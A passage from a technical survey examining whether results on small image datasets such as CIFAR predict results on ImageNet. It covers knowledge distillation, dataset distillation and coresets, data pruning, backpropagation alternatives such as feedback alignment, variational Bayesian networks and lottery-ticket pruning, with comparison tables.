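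So the number of images may matter even when the classes and resolution stay fixed, but these gaps are tiny. All of them are smaller than the margin of error on a single accuracy, which is about 0.35 points with 50,000 test images and accuracy around 80%. Even the 30% subset has over seven times as many images as CIFAR-100, so the experiment doesn't test datasets as small as those on which the rivals led by 2 points.

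An earlier study is strong evidence that the original loss doesn't need a large dataset. In *Knowledge distillation*, Beyer, Zhai and colleagues (2021) used only the KL term to train a ResNet-50 on four datasets with between 1,020 and about 76,000 training images. They gave the teacher and student the same crop of each image and blended pairs of images to create new inputs. On all four datasets, the student eventually matched a much larger teacher, in some cases after hundreds of thousands of epochs or more. The student overfitted when trained with precomputed soft labels, which don't change with the student's crop. Beyer and colleagues didn't test DKD or DIST, so their results can't show whether those methods would still have performed better. But the results show that a poor result on a small dataset may come from training that is still too short or from mismatched crops.

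The teacher's confidence may be another reason why the dataset matters. Zhao and colleagues note that networks can reach 100% training accuracy on CIFAR-100. If the teacher is nearly certain about every training image, the 1 − q_y weight removes almost all the information about wrong classes, and DKD has a problem to fix. The problem should be milder on ImageNet, which is harder to fit. Hao and colleagues' tuning results are consistent with this. Of the six values of β they tried on ImageNet, 1 was the best, with an accuracy of 80.96%, the same as the original method. The worst was 8, with 79.86%, although 8 was the best setting for Zhao and colleagues' CIFAR-100 pair. But the networks and recipes also differed, and none of these studies directly compared the teachers' confidence on the two datasets.

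### Feature matching falls behind on ImageNet itself

The results for feature methods point more clearly to the recipe or the networks. The table gives accuracy in percent. The teacher and student are ResNet-32×4 and ResNet-8×4 in the first column, ResNet-34 and ResNet-18 in the second, and ResNet-152 and ResNet-50 in the third.

| Method | CIFAR-100, older recipe | ImageNet, older recipe | ImageNet, stronger recipe |
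|---|---|---|---|
| No teacher | 72.50 | 69.75 | 79.80 |
| Original | 73.33 | 71.03 | 80.55 |
| CRD | 75.51 | 71.17 | 79.33 |
| ReviewKD | 75.63 | 71.61 | 80.06 |
| DKD | 76.32 | 71.70 | 80.49 |
| DIST | 76.31 | 72.07 | 80.61 |

With the older recipe, the CIFAR-100 ranking matched the ImageNet ranking almost perfectly, apart from a virtual tie between DKD and DIST. The ranking changed between the two ImageNet columns, even though both use the same dataset. CRD and ReviewKD went from beating the original method to losing to it, and CRD did worse than training without a teacher. With twice as many epochs and slightly stronger regularization, ReviewKD was still 0.57 points behind the original method, and it took about 66% more computing time.

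Hao and colleagues suggest that a student can't usefully copy the internal features of a very different network. With BEiTv2-L, a large vision transformer, as the teacher, all four feature methods they tested did worse than training without a teacher, while the original method rose to 80.89%. They didn't run the feature methods on CIFAR-100 with the stronger recipe, so it's unclear whether a longer CIFAR experiment would have shown the same weakness.

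### Newer methods that beat the original on ImageNet

Even with a strong training recipe, the original method can lower a student's accuracy. Huang and colleagues had already tried such a recipe on ImageNet, with 450 epochs, heavy augmentation and a ResNet-50 teacher that was 80.1% accurate. A ResNet-18 reached 73.4% alone, 72.6% with the original method and 74.5% with DIST. For MobileNetV2, the figures were 73.6%, 71.7% and 74.4%. With a larger student, a ResNet-50 taught by a Swin-L transformer, DIST beat the original method by only 0.2 points.

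The size of the gap between teacher and student is the most likely explanation for the conflict with Hao and colleagues' results. Hao and colleagues paired small students with fairly weak teachers, and larger students with strong ones. When Huang and colleagues gave small students a strong teacher, the original method did worse than training without a teacher, much as Cho and Hariharan had found. The optimizers also differed, so this explanation isn't certain.

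Feature matching can also work well on ImageNet. *ScaleKD* (Fan, Liu and colleagues, 2024) converts the student's features into a transformer-like form before comparing them with the teacher's. It also removes the average part of the signal in one of the comparisons, because that part hides finer differences, and passes some student features through the teacher's last stage. A ResNet-50 trained this way reached 82.03% after 300 epochs and 82.55% after 600. Hao and colleagues' best results for the original method were 81.10% and 81.68% after the same numbers of epochs, although it reached 83.08% after 4,800. The lead of about 1 point isn't a controlled comparison, because Fan and colleagues used a different teacher and recipe, and their loss includes the original KL term. The result is still hard to reconcile with the idea that feature methods are generally unsuited to large datasets.

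Other recent claims are harder to assess because the baselines haven't changed. *Consistently Informative Soft-Label Temperature for Knowledge Distillation* (2026) reports 71.97% and 72.75% for two teacher-student pairs on ImageNet, against 71.03% and 70.50% for the original method. Zhao and colleagues published the same baseline figures in 2022, and the 71.03% is more than 2 points below what Hao and colleagues achieved for the same pair with the stronger recipe. *Temperature-Adaptive Transformed Teacher Matching* (2026) also follows the training protocols of earlier work on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. Testing on ImageNet is better than testing on CIFAR-100 alone, but it doesn't answer Hao and colleagues' objection if the recipe stays the same.

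Research on language models suggests that with enough data, distillation itself may offer no advantage. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) found that students trained on a large amount of text did no better than models trained without a teacher on the same amount, even when the teacher was well chosen, and did worse with other teachers. Students trained on ImageNet go through the same images hundreds of times, so even ImageNet may be too small to show whether this also happens with image models.

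## Re-tests of dataset distillation and data selection

Dataset distillation produces a tiny synthetic training set, often with 10 or 50 images per class, that is meant to train a network almost as well as the full dataset. It differs from knowledge distillation, which produces a small network. The tiny set needs little storage and makes it faster to train many networks, for instance when searching for a good architecture. A coreset has the same purpose but consists of real images from the original dataset. The baseline for both is a random selection of real images, usually with the same number from each class.

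Several distillation methods beat that baseline easily on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, some couldn't run, some did little better than random images, and some owed their high accuracy to their labels rather than their images.

### Matching gradients and training trajectories

Let D be the real dataset, S the synthetic one, and L the training loss. The goal is to find the S that minimizes

L(θ_S; D), where θ_S = the weights that minimize L(θ; S).

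Solving this directly means training a new network after every change to the synthetic images, so most methods minimize something easier.

The method in *Dataset Condensation with Gradient Matching* (Zhao, Mopuri and Bilen, 2020) computes a network's gradient on a batch of real images and again on a batch of synthetic ones. It changes the synthetic pixels to bring the two gradients closer together, trains the network briefly on the synthetic images, and repeats.

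Trajectory matching, from *Dataset Distillation by Matching Training Trajectories* (2022), compares longer stretches of training. It first trains many networks on the real data and saves their weights along the way. It then repeats four steps:

1. Pick a saved network, with weights θ_t.
2. Train a copy of it on the synthetic images for N steps, which gives weights θ̂.
3. Look up θ_{t+M}, the weights that the original network reached after M more steps on real data.
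4. Change the synthetic pixels to reduce ‖θ̂ − θ_{t+M}‖² / ‖θ_t − θ_{t+M}‖².

The ratio is 0 if the synthetic images bring the network to exactly the same point as the real data did, and 1 if the network ends up no closer to that point than it started. *Towards Lossless Dataset Distillation via Difficulty-Aligned Trajectory Matching* (2023) introduced DATM, a variant that matches only part of the training. On CIFAR-10, matching the later part helped larger synthetic sets, while matching the early part tended to hurt them.

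### Running out of memory

To carry out step 4, the computer has to trace the effect of each pixel through all N training steps, so it keeps a record of every step in memory. *Scaling Up Dataset Distillation to ImageNet-1K with Constant Memory* (Cui, Wang and colleagues, 2022) measured this memory use. On CIFAR-100, 10 steps took 5.6 gigabytes and 100 steps took 31.5. With 50 steps and batches of 100 images, trajectory matching needed 17.1 gigabytes on CIFAR-100. On ImageNet, even with the pictures shrunk to 64×64, it needed 79.9 gigabytes, more than the 49 available on the team's graphics processor.

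The batch size and number of steps were the same on both datasets, so having 1,000 classes can't explain this increase in memory use. The images in the 1,000-class dataset had four times as many pixels, and the network had one more layer. The usual 224×224 crop has 12 times as many pixels as those images, so memory use would approach a terabyte if it grew in proportion.

More classes mean more synthetic images to optimize. With ten images per class, a synthetic CIFAR-10 contains about 307,000 color values. A synthetic ImageNet at 224×224 contains about 1.5 billion, or 4,900 times as many, because it has 100 times as many classes and each image has 49 times as many pixels. FRePo, a method that has to process all its synthetic images at once, couldn't handle more than two per class on ImageNet. Another method, distribution matching (DM), makes the average features of synthetic images resemble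 those of real ones. Each update took 5 minutes on ImageNet, so DM's usual 20,000 updates would have taken more than two months.

Nobody knew whether trajectory matching would keep its CIFAR-10 advantage on ImageNet until Cui and colleagues got it to run there. They rearranged the calculation so that the computer stores only one training step at a time, which cut memory use from 79.9 gigabytes to 13.9 without changing the result.

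### Trajectory matching with 1,000 classes

Once trajectory matching could run on ImageNet, it barely outperformed random images. The table gives accuracy in percent for small convolutional networks trained with hard labels. The Tiny ImageNet row comes from *Rethinking Dataset Distillation* (Dey, Sahdev and colleagues, 2026), and the other rows come from Cui and colleagues.

| Dataset | Classes | Random, 10 per class | Trajectory matching, 10 per class | Random, 50 per class | Trajectory matching, 50 per class |
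|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 31.0 | 65.3 | 50.6 | 71.6 |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 18.6 | 40.6 | 34.7 | 47.7 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 200 | 6.9 | 20.1 | 18.6 | 28.2 |
| ImageNet at 64×64 | 1,000 | 3.6 | 4.4 | 15.3 | 18.1 |

With ten images per class, the gain over random selection falls from 34 points on CIFAR-10 to 13 on Tiny ImageNet and less than 1 on ImageNet. The drop between Tiny ImageNet and ImageNet may be due to the number of classes or the number of real images, but not to resolution or network size, since both teams used the same resolution and a four-layer network. However, Cui and colleagues report the ImageNet results after 1,500 updates and describe progress with hard labels as extremely slow, so longer optimization might have produced a larger gain.

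They improved the method by adding soft labels from the networks trained on real data. Accuracy on ImageNet rose to 17.8% with 10 images per class and 27.9% with 50. However, the random images in their comparison kept their hard labels. In a further experiment with one image per class, random photographs scored 0.5% with hard labels and about 5.3% with soft labels. The full method reached 7.7%, so the soft labels alone account for about two-thirds of its gain over random photographs with hard labels.

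### SRe2L

Yin, Xing and Shen (2023), in *Squeeze, Recover and Relabel*, were the first to distill all of ImageNet at 224×224. Their method, SRe2L, trains the network and makes the images in separate steps.

In the "squeeze" stage, a network trains on the real data in the ordinary way. The "recover" stage freezes that network, starts from random noise, and changes the pixels of each synthetic image x to minimize

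CE(y, p(x)) + α Σ_l ( ‖μ_l(x) − m_l‖ + ‖σ²_l(x) − v_l‖ ).

The first term is low when the network assigns the image to its intended class, y. In the second term, μ_l and σ²_l are the mean and variance of the values inside layer l for a batch of synthetic images, and m_l and v_l are the corresponding averages recorded during training on real data. Many networks store these averages in their batch normalization layers, which use them to keep values in a steady range. In the "relabel" stage, the network assigns soft labels to many random crops of each finished image.

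This procedure doesn't need to trace a pixel's effect through a series of training steps. With the same small network on Tiny ImageNet, it used 4.2 gigabytes of memory, compared with 48.9 for trajectory matching, and each update was about 50 times faster.

With 50 images per class, SRe2L reached 46.8% on ImageNet with a ResNet-18 and 60.8% with a ResNet-101. Yin and colleagues compared these results with the 27.9% from Cui and colleagues, but that figure came from a small network on 64×64 images, which reached only 33.8% when trained on all of ImageNet. They also didn't include a baseline of randomly chosen real images. They had left out MNIST and CIFAR to emphasize large datasets, so testing on ImageNet didn't prevent this mistake.

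### Random photographs with the same labels

*A Label is Worth a Thousand Images in Dataset Distillation* (Qin, Deng and Alvarez-Melis, 2024) added the missing baseline by replacing SRe2L's synthetic images with random ImageNet photographs and keeping its labeling procedure, which produces 300 soft labels per image. It also tested random photographs with a single soft label each. The table shows the ImageNet accuracy of a ResNet-18, in percent.

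| Images per class | Random, hard labels | Random, one soft label | Random, 300 soft labels | SRe2L, 300 soft labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 6.6 | 1.6 | 2.9 |
| 10 | 3.9 | 23.9 | 25.8 | 21.3 |
| 50 | 20.4 | 47.9 | 54.3 | 46.8 |
| 200 | 37.8 | 56.8 | 57.7 | 57.0 |

With 50 images per class, replacing hard labels with 300 soft labels per image adds 34 points, and then replacing the photographs with synthetic images subtracts 7.5. Even with only one soft label each, photographs slightly outperform SRe2L, and they need 1/300 of the label storage.

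The best labels for very small sets came from networks whose training was stopped early. On Tiny ImageNet, the network whose labels worked best with one image per class had "bison" as its top prediction for a photograph of a German shepherd, with a probability of only 2%. Its labels were still useful because the probabilities roughly reflected which classes resemble one another.

On CIFAR, synthetic images have an advantage that labels don't explain. Ra-BPTT, which solves the original two-level problem more directly and learns its own soft labels, scored 69.4% on CIFAR-10 with ten images per class, against 46.3% for random photographs with soft labels. Its lead was only 13 points on CIFAR-100, and on Tiny ImageNet it was 3 points behind. The lead is probably smaller on CIFAR-100 than on CIFAR-10 because CIFAR-100 has more classes or fewer real images per class.

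Soft labels also undermine the goal of making a dataset small. Xiao and He (2024), in *Are Large-scale Soft Labels Necessary for Large-scale Dataset Distillation?*, calculated that the labels for 200 synthetic images per class take up 113 gigabytes, compared with 145 gigabytes for ImageNet itself. They attributed the need for so many labels to SRe2L's images, which are too alike within each class. The average cosine similarity between the features of images in the same class was about 0.84, compared with 0.70 for real photographs. Optimizing the images of each class together lowered the similarity to 0.79. They could then keep only 2.8 gigabytes of labels and still gain 2.6 points of accuracy.

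### The same images with three kinds of labels

Dey and colleagues compared five large-scale distillation methods and several coresets on ImageNet under three conditions. They trained a ResNet-18 student network with hard labels, with one fixed soft label per image, or with abundant soft labels, meaning a new soft label for each altered copy of an image.

Besides SRe2L, the distillation methods were DWA, which perturbs the network's weights to make SRe2L's images more varied; D4M and Minimax Diffusion, which use image generators; and RDED. RDED cuts patches from real photographs, keeps those that a trained network scores as most realistic, and joins several into one picture, so it hardly synthesizes anything.

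The strongest coreset used EL2N, which scores how difficult an image is:

EL2N(x) = the average over training of ‖p(x) − y‖.

Here p(x) is the vector of predicted probabilities, and y has a 1 for the correct class and 0 elsewhere. "EL2N, hardest" keeps the images with the highest scores, while "EL2N, best" keeps whichever range of scores works best for the size of the set. The table gives accuracy in percent.

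| Training images | Hard labels, 10 per class | Hard labels, 50 per class | One soft label, 50 per class | Abundant soft labels, 50 per class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SRe2L | 2.8 | 9.8 | 27.6 | 52.6 |
| DWA | 2.6 | 8.3 | 28.4 | 53.3 |
| Minimax Diffusion | 6.3 | 19.6 | 40.3 | 57.8 |
| D4M | 5.7 | 21.6 | 44.3 | 58.1 |
| RDED | 14.3 | 38.5 | 38.8 | 54.4 |
| Random | 5.1 | 28.5 | 48.5 | 58.1 |
| EL2N, hardest | 1.7 | 7.0 | 44.1 | 58.2 |
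| EL2N, best | 10.3 | 38.1 | 48.8 | 59.2 |

With hard labels and 50 images per class, SRe2L's images are almost 19 points worse than random photographs. RDED is the only distillation method that beats random photographs, and its images are made of pieces of photographs. With abundant soft labels, the gap between the best and worst sets in the table shrinks from 31.5 points to 6.6. The hardest images by EL2N score are 21 points behind random selection with hard labels, but level with it with abundant soft labels.

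The ranking also changes. RDED leads random images by 10 points with hard labels, but trails them by nearly 10 with one soft label and by almost 4 with many. All three comparisons use ImageNet and the same network, although Dey and colleagues used a different optimizer for the two soft-label conditions. An experimenter could therefore reach opposite conclusions about RDED using ImageNet alone.

With abundant soft labels, accuracy depended mainly on the amount of training. Given the same computation as the 50-image sets, the full dataset reached 62.5%, only about 4 points above random selection. Beyond 50 to 100 images per class, using more or better images made little difference unless training also lasted longer. Dey and colleagues saw the same pattern with two other teachers, including a deliberately weak one. They recommend against evaluating distilled images with abundant soft labels,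 because the results are a poor measure of the images' quality.

With ten images per class and abundant soft labels, however, all five distilled sets beat random photographs by 2 to 5 points. Distillation can therefore help when the set is very small, though the best coreset, GraphCut, beat all five.

In *Unifying Dataset Pruning and Distillation for Efficient Large-scale Compression*, Xiao, Liu and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern with a different training recipe. With 50 images per class, SRe2L reached 52.6% accuracy with soft labels, compared with 57.2% for random selection. With hard labels, it reached 3.8%, compared with 20.6%. The random baseline with hard labels was 8 points lower than in Dey and colleagues' experiments, so results for distilled sets in one paper can't be compared with results for random images in another.

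### Larger networks on the same dataset

Dey and colleagues also tested four older distillation methods on Tiny ImageNet and three of them on CIFAR-100. With hard labels, trajectory matching clearly beat both random images and K-centers, a coreset method that picks images spread across the data. On Tiny ImageNet with ten images per class, trajectory matching scored 20.1%, K-centers 11.4% and random selection 6.9%. With fixed soft labels, trajectory matching and random selection both scored 26.1%, and K-centers scored 27.1%. For this comparison, the team used a teacher model's labels in place of any that a method had learned. This allows a fair comparison of the images, but may hurt a method such as DATM, which optimizes its images and labels together.

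Gradient matching can do worse than random selection even on a small dataset. On CIFAR-100 with hard labels, it reached 28.4% accuracy with ten images per class, compared with 18.6% for random selection, but with 50 images per class it reached 30.6%, compared with 34.7%. Researchers could have found this weakness without ImageNet by testing larger synthetic sets.

The obvious next step for trajectory matching was a larger network, but Dey and colleagues first checked whether the matching loss was a good measure of training set quality. They trained networks on several distilled sets and coresets for Tiny ImageNet, then calculated the rank correlation between the matching loss and the test error. The loss varied from set to set with the small four-layer network but was nearly constant with a ResNet-18, even though the sets produced networks of very different accuracy.

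They then ran DATM itself with a ResNet-18. With 50 images per class, the loss changed only in the third decimal place after 10,000 updates, and accuracy was only 2 to 3 points higher than with the real images the method had started from. Running it five times as long didn't help. The dataset was still Tiny ImageNet, so more classes or higher resolution can't have caused this failure. The network's size is a likely cause, but a ResNet-18 also differs from the small network in design, and it needed so much memory that the team could use only 20 synthetic training steps per match.

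SRe2L's loss has a similar problem on ImageNet. Dey and colleagues compared the loss with test performance across 158 combinations of training set and size, and found zero or negative rank correlation after correcting for the number of images. Lowering the loss evidently doesn't make the images better for training, which helps explain why SRe2L could run at full scale and still do worse than randomly chosen photographs.

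### Pruning scores on ImageNet

Data pruning, which removes the least useful images from a training set, is a milder form of coreset selection. Most early pruning experiments used variants of MNIST and CIFAR. *Beyond neural scaling laws* (Sorscher, Geirhos and colleagues, 2022) used ImageNet to test eight existing scores for ranking images. Besides EL2N, these included forgetting, which counts how often a network learns an image and later gets it wrong, and memorization, which measures how much having an image in the training set helps the network label that image.

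Earlier researchers had used EL2N to discard half of CIFAR-10 or a quarter of CIFAR-100 without losing accuracy. On ImageNet, only a few of the eight scores matched full-data accuracy once about 20% of the images were removed. CIFAR-100 was therefore a much better guide than CIFAR-10 to how much of ImageNet could be pruned. Sorscher and colleagues suggest that ImageNet may be harder to prune because its creators had already filtered out uninformative images.

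Most of the scores still beat random pruning, so this is a much weaker failure than SRe2L's. The memorization score did especially well but takes a lot of computation. The team's own score groups images by their self-supervised features and treats those farthest from a group's center as the hardest. It needs no labels, and it matched or beat memorization when at least 70% to 80% of the data was kept.

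All the scores amplified class imbalance, as some active learning rules do, and this lowered accuracy. Sorscher and colleagues had to partially balance the classes in every ImageNet experiment, so the scores' advantage over random pruning includes the effect of this correction. Imbalance does far more damage when the set is tiny, and ignoring the classes can remove some of them entirely. Xiao and colleagues used EL2N to choose the easiest ImageNet images, averaging 50 per class. With hard labels, accuracy was 0.3% when they ignored the classes and 31.1% when they took 50 images from each.

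Hard images are more useful for training when data is abundant, but easy ones are better when it is scarce, because a network has to learn the basics before it can learn the exceptions. Sorscher and colleagues derived this from a mathematical model of a very simple classifier and confirmed it with a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. The CIFAR-10 result also held in ImageNet experiments by Xiao and colleagues, where choosing the hardest images instead of the easiest, with balanced classes, lowered accuracy from 31.1% to 4.2%.

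Dey and colleagues used the same principle to improve RDED. Their method, CA2D, first selects real images whose difficulty suits the planned amount of training, then cuts and joins patches from them. On ImageNet with hard labels and 50 images per class, it reached 41.7%, compared with 38.5% for RDED. On CIFAR-100, it scored 34.4%, about the same as random selection at 34.7% and far below trajectory matching at 46.3%. Dey and colleagues attribute this to the low resolution of CIFAR images. Anyone who had tried CA2D on CIFAR-100 first would probably have abandoned it.

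## Comparison cases: learning rules, uncertainty estimates and network pruning

Nearly all the methods discussed so far rely on backpropagation, the standard procedure for calculating how much each weight contributed to a network's error. Researchers have proposed several replacements, partly because the brain probably can't run backpropagation. Some worked on MNIST and CIFAR-10 but failed on ImageNet, where modified versions later succeeded. Bayesian neural networks and a well-known pruning procedure have similar histories.

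### Feedback alignment

Backpropagation sends an error signal backward through the network, one layer at a time. The signal for layer l is

δ_l = (W_{l+1}ᵀ δ_{l+1}) ⊙ φ′(a_l).

Here W_{l+1} holds the weights between layer l and the next layer, and the transpose, ᵀ, sends the error signal backward through them. φ′(a_l) is the slope of each unit's response, and ⊙ means multiplying unit by unit. Each weight then changes in proportion to the product of the activity coming into it and the error signal of the unit it feeds. In a brain, the forward and backward connections would be separate synapses, and Akrout, Wilson and colleagues (2019) point out in *Deep Learning without Weight Transport* that there is no known way to keep one set an exact copy of the other.

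Feedback alignment replaces W_{l+1}ᵀ with a fixed random matrix, B_{l+1}. It can still work because the forward weights come to resemble the random ones during training. The error signal is useful as long as it points within 90 degrees of the true one. In small networks, the angle between the two signals falls from about 90 degrees to about 45.

*Greedy Layerwise Learning Can Scale to ImageNet* (Belilovsky, Eickenberg and Oyallon, 2019) uses feedback alignment to illustrate how badly small datasets can mislead. Feedback alignment reached 63% accuracy on CIFAR-10, against 68% for backpropagation, but only 6.6% on ImageNet, against 50.9%.

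These figures come from two studies that used different kinds of network. The CIFAR-10 pair is from *Assessing the Scalability of Biologically-Motivated Deep Learning Algorithms and Architectures* (Bartunov, Santoro and colleagues, 2018), which avoided ordinary convolutional networks because they reuse the same weights at every position in the image, which a brain presumably can't do. The ImageNet pair is from *Biologically-Plausible Learning Algorithms Can Scale to Large Datasets* (Xiao, Chen and colleagues, 2018), which used AlexNet, a convolutional network. Bartunov and colleagues also tested on ImageNet, where feedback alignment reached 6.9% and backpropagation 28.6%. Within their study, feedback alignment still fails severely on ImageNet, but the gap grows from 5 points to 22, not 44.

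The CIFAR-10 result is also less impressive than it looks. AlexNet reaches 89% on CIFAR-10, so a baseline of 68% is low. An accuracy of 63% is little evidence that a method can train a deep network, because Belilovsky and colleagues got 61% from a convolutional network with a single hidden layer. On ImageNet, the same kind of one-layer network scored 12.3%, almost twice as much as feedback alignment.

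### Deeper networks fail on CIFAR-10 too

In *Feedback alignment in deep convolutional networks*, Moskovitz, Litwin-Kumar and Abbott (2018) tested the same rules on all three datasets, using simple networks and deeper ones with nine convolutional layers. The table gives accuracy in percent. In the third rule, the feedback weights have the same signs as the forward weights and match their overall size.

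| Learning rule | MNIST | CIFAR-10, simple | CIFAR-10, deeper | ImageNet, simple | ImageNet, deeper |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backpropagation | 99.2 | 82.8 | 89.0 | 20.5 | 54.5 |
| Feedback alignment | 98.9 | 73.4 | 64.4 | 4.8 | 5.5 |
| Sign-based feedback | 99.3 | 82.3 | 87.4 | 21.1 | 45.6 |

On MNIST, the three learning rules are almost equal. On CIFAR-10, the deeper network raised backpropagation's accuracy by 6 points and lowered feedback alignment's by 9, widening the gap between them from 9 points to 25. Testing a good network on CIFAR-10 would therefore have exposed the problem. The dataset matters too. With the deeper networks, feedback alignment reached almost three-quarters of backpropagation's accuracy on CIFAR-10 but only a tenth on ImageNet.

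*Overcoming Rank Collapse in Feedback Alignment* (Boeshertz, Pascanu and Clopath, 2026) reports an even clearer case. With a ResNet-18, plain feedback alignment scored close to random guessing on both CIFAR-100 (1.1%) and STL-10 (10.2%). STL-10 has ten classes and only 5,000 labeled training images, so the method can fail without a large number of classes or images.

They trace it to updates that keep pointing in the same few directions. In a network with four convolutional layers, they measured how many independent directions 100 successive updates covered. Backpropagation's updates covered nearly 100, while those from feedback alignment ended at about 12. Batch normalization spread the updates across more directions, as did Muon, an optimizer that strengthens the weaker directions in each update. Adding random noise to the updates didn't help, so the extra directions have to come from the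 learning signal itself.

With both changes, feedback alignment on AlexNet reached 76.4% on STL-10, 49.0% on CIFAR-100 and 20.2% on ImageNet. Backpropagation with the same changes reached 86.1%, 69.3% and 56.6%. The unmodified version of feedback alignment scored only 0.1% on ImageNet, so the changes helped a lot, but the gap to backpropagation is still much wider there than on the small datasets. The best ImageNet result for feedback alignment was 27.4%, with a ResNet-18, against 68.2% for backpropagation.

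### Feedback that isn't random

Sign-symmetry gives each backward weight the sign of the corresponding forward weight but ignores its size. In Xiao and colleagues' ImageNet tests, a ResNet-18 reached 62.1% accuracy with sign-symmetry and 66.9% with backpropagation, while AlexNet reached 52.4% with sign-symmetry and 50.9% with backpropagation. Bartunov and colleagues hadn't tested sign-symmetry. They had warned that their ImageNet networks might need more careful tuning and that it was too early to reject the methods they did test.

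The gap looks larger against a stronger baseline. With a ResNet-18, Akrout and colleagues got almost the same accuracy from sign-symmetry (62.2% in its best setup), but their backpropagation baseline reached 69.9%. With a ResNet-50, sign-symmetry reached 67.4% and backpropagation reached 77.1%.

Their own method, the weight mirror, learns the backward weights. From time to time, a layer sends out random noise x, and the next layer receives y = Wx. If the noise values are independent, with mean zero and variance σ², then

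E[x yᵀ] = E[x xᵀ] Wᵀ = σ² Wᵀ.

The network can therefore recover the transposed weights without copying them by averaging the products of the two layers' activity. A second method applies the same update and the same decay, λ, to each forward weight and the corresponding backward weight, so the difference between them is multiplied by 1 − λ at every step. On ImageNet with a ResNet-50, the two methods reached 76.6% and 76.1% accuracy, within about a percentage point of backpropagation.

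A success on ImageNet can be fragile too. In *Two Routes to Scalable Credit Assignment without Weight Symmetry*, Kunin, Nayebi and colleagues (2020) reimplemented the weight mirror and got 63.5% accuracy with a ResNet-18, compared with about 70% in the original experiment. Trying 824 combinations of settings raised this only to 64.1%, and settings that worked for a ResNet-18 failed completely on other networks. The team's improved version reached 67.9%. The team matched backpropagation, even with 152 layers, only by using rules that need more direct information about the forward weights, which makes them harder to reconcile with biology.

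### Training one layer at a time

Greedy layerwise training avoids sending errors through the whole network. It trains the first layer together with a small temporary classifier, freezes that layer, discards the classifier, and repeats the process for the next layer.

Earlier versions were already weak on CIFAR-10, where Belilovsky and colleagues report accuracies of 73% to 82%. Their own version reached 88.3%, against 89.7% for the same network trained all at once. They used wide layers, shrank the images without discarding information, and averaged each layer's output over four quadrants of the image before classifying it, which kept the computation manageable on large images. With these choices, their version reached 58.1% on ImageNet, slightly more than AlexNet's 56.5%.

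With larger temporary classifiers, which gave each training problem three hidden layers instead of one, accuracy rose by 3 points to 91.7% on CIFAR-10 and by almost 12 points to 69.7% on ImageNet. The CIFAR-10 results correctly indicated that larger classifiers would help, but the gain was much smaller than on ImageNet. With VGG-11, a standard network, layerwise training reached 67.6% on ImageNet and ordinary training 67.9%. This version still uses backpropagation within each three-layer problem, so it shows that a network can learn without error signals that cross all its layers, but not that each layer can learn alone.

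That limit persists in newer work. Wu, Liu and Chen (2026), in *The Price of Locality*, analyzed Forward-Forward, which trains all layers simultaneously, each with its own objective and no error signal from the others. Each layer's updates change the input to the next layer while that layer is still learning. They proved an upper bound on the resulting error, under conditions that are most plausible early in training, and argued that the layers' representations also become less varied with depth. Belilovsky and colleagues avoid the changing inputs by freezing each layer before training the next. *Increasing Width Allows Greedy Layer-wise Training to Rival End-to-End Backpropagation* (2026) suggests wider layers as another remedy, at least in self-supervised learning.

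### Learning rules in 2026

Direct feedback alignment sends the output error straight to every layer through fixed random matrices, so all layers can update in parallel. In *Nonlinear Direct Feedback Alignment for Scalable Backpropagation-Free Training*, Lin, Fan and colleagues (2026) replace these matrices with small networks that learn to predict the labels from each layer's output. A ResNet-32 trained this way reached 61.3% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 44.2% with the fixed matrices and 69.2% with backpropagation.

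That test split the network into only three modules and used backpropagation inside each one. On CIFAR-10, where the team also tried finer splits, the new method reached 85.4% with four modules and 81.5% with 16, while backpropagation reached 92.2%. The ImageNet result therefore comes from an easier version of the problem than the hardest CIFAR-10 test, and it can't show how the method would do on ImageNet if every layer relied on direct feedback.

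Other learning rules have yet to carry over fully from CIFAR-10 to ImageNet. *Credit Assignment via Neural Manifold Noise Correlation* (2026) describes a rule that worked on CIFAR-10 with direct feedback from the output. On ImageNet, direct feedback was unstable or much less accurate, so the researchers passed errors back layer by layer instead, and accuracy was still lower than with backpropagation. *The Forward-Backward Disconnect* (2026) collects the best results for each family of alternatives to backpropagation. For equilibrium propagation, a method that compares two settled states of a network, it lists an 11.7% error on CIFAR-10 but no result on the full ImageNet.

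### Bayesian networks and uncertainty

An ordinary network has one value for each weight. A variational Bayesian network learns a distribution q(w) over the weights, usually a mean and a spread for each, by minimizing

−E_q[log p(data | w)] + KL(q(w) ‖ p(w)).

The first term rewards fitting the data, and the second keeps q close to a prior distribution, p. To make a prediction, the network averages the outputs from several random draws of its weights. If those outputs differ, its confidence falls, which should make it less likely to be confidently wrong on unusual images.

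Ovadia, Fertig and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, compared methods for estimating uncertainty on increasingly distorted images. Variational networks were promising on MNIST and CIFAR-10 but hard to get working on ImageNet, where the team tested only a version with distributions in the last layer. Ensembles, which average the predictions of several separately trained networks, did best overall. The methods' ranking on MNIST was a poor predictor of their ranking on the other datasets, though the ranking was mostly consistent across those others.

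This failure is practical, because no ImageNet score for a full variational network was available for comparison. Better optimizers have since largely solved the problem. In *Practical Deep Learning with Bayesian Principles* (2019), Osawa, Swaroop and colleagues trained variational networks on ImageNet with accuracy similar to that of a standard optimizer. In *Variational Learning is Effective for Large Deep Networks* (2024), Shen, Daheim and colleagues used a variational method that matched or beat the Adam optimizer on ImageNet and in training the language model GPT-2, with nearly the same amount of computation.

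### Lottery tickets

Pruning normally happens after training. Frankle and Carbin (2018), in *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, proposed that a large network contains a much smaller one that could have reached the same accuracy by itself, if it had started from the same random weights. They looked for these "winning tickets" in four steps:

1. Save the network's random starting weights, θ₀, and train it.
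2. Delete a share of the weights, choosing those closest to zero.
3. Reset the remaining weights to their values in θ₀.
4. Train again, and repeat until the network is small enough.

On MNIST and CIFAR-10, this procedure produced networks with less than 10% to 20% of the original weights that matched the full network's accuracy. With deeper networks on CIFAR-10, however, it worked only if the learning rate was lower or rose gradually at the start. Gale, Elsen and Hooker (2019) then found in *The State of Sparsity in Deep Neural Networks* that it failed with a ResNet-50 on ImageNet.

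In *Stabilizing the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2019), Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues fixed this by changing step 3 to reset the weights to θ_k, their values 0.1% to 7% of the way through training. This "rewinding" let them remove 80% of a ResNet-50's weights and still match the full network's ImageNet accuracy.

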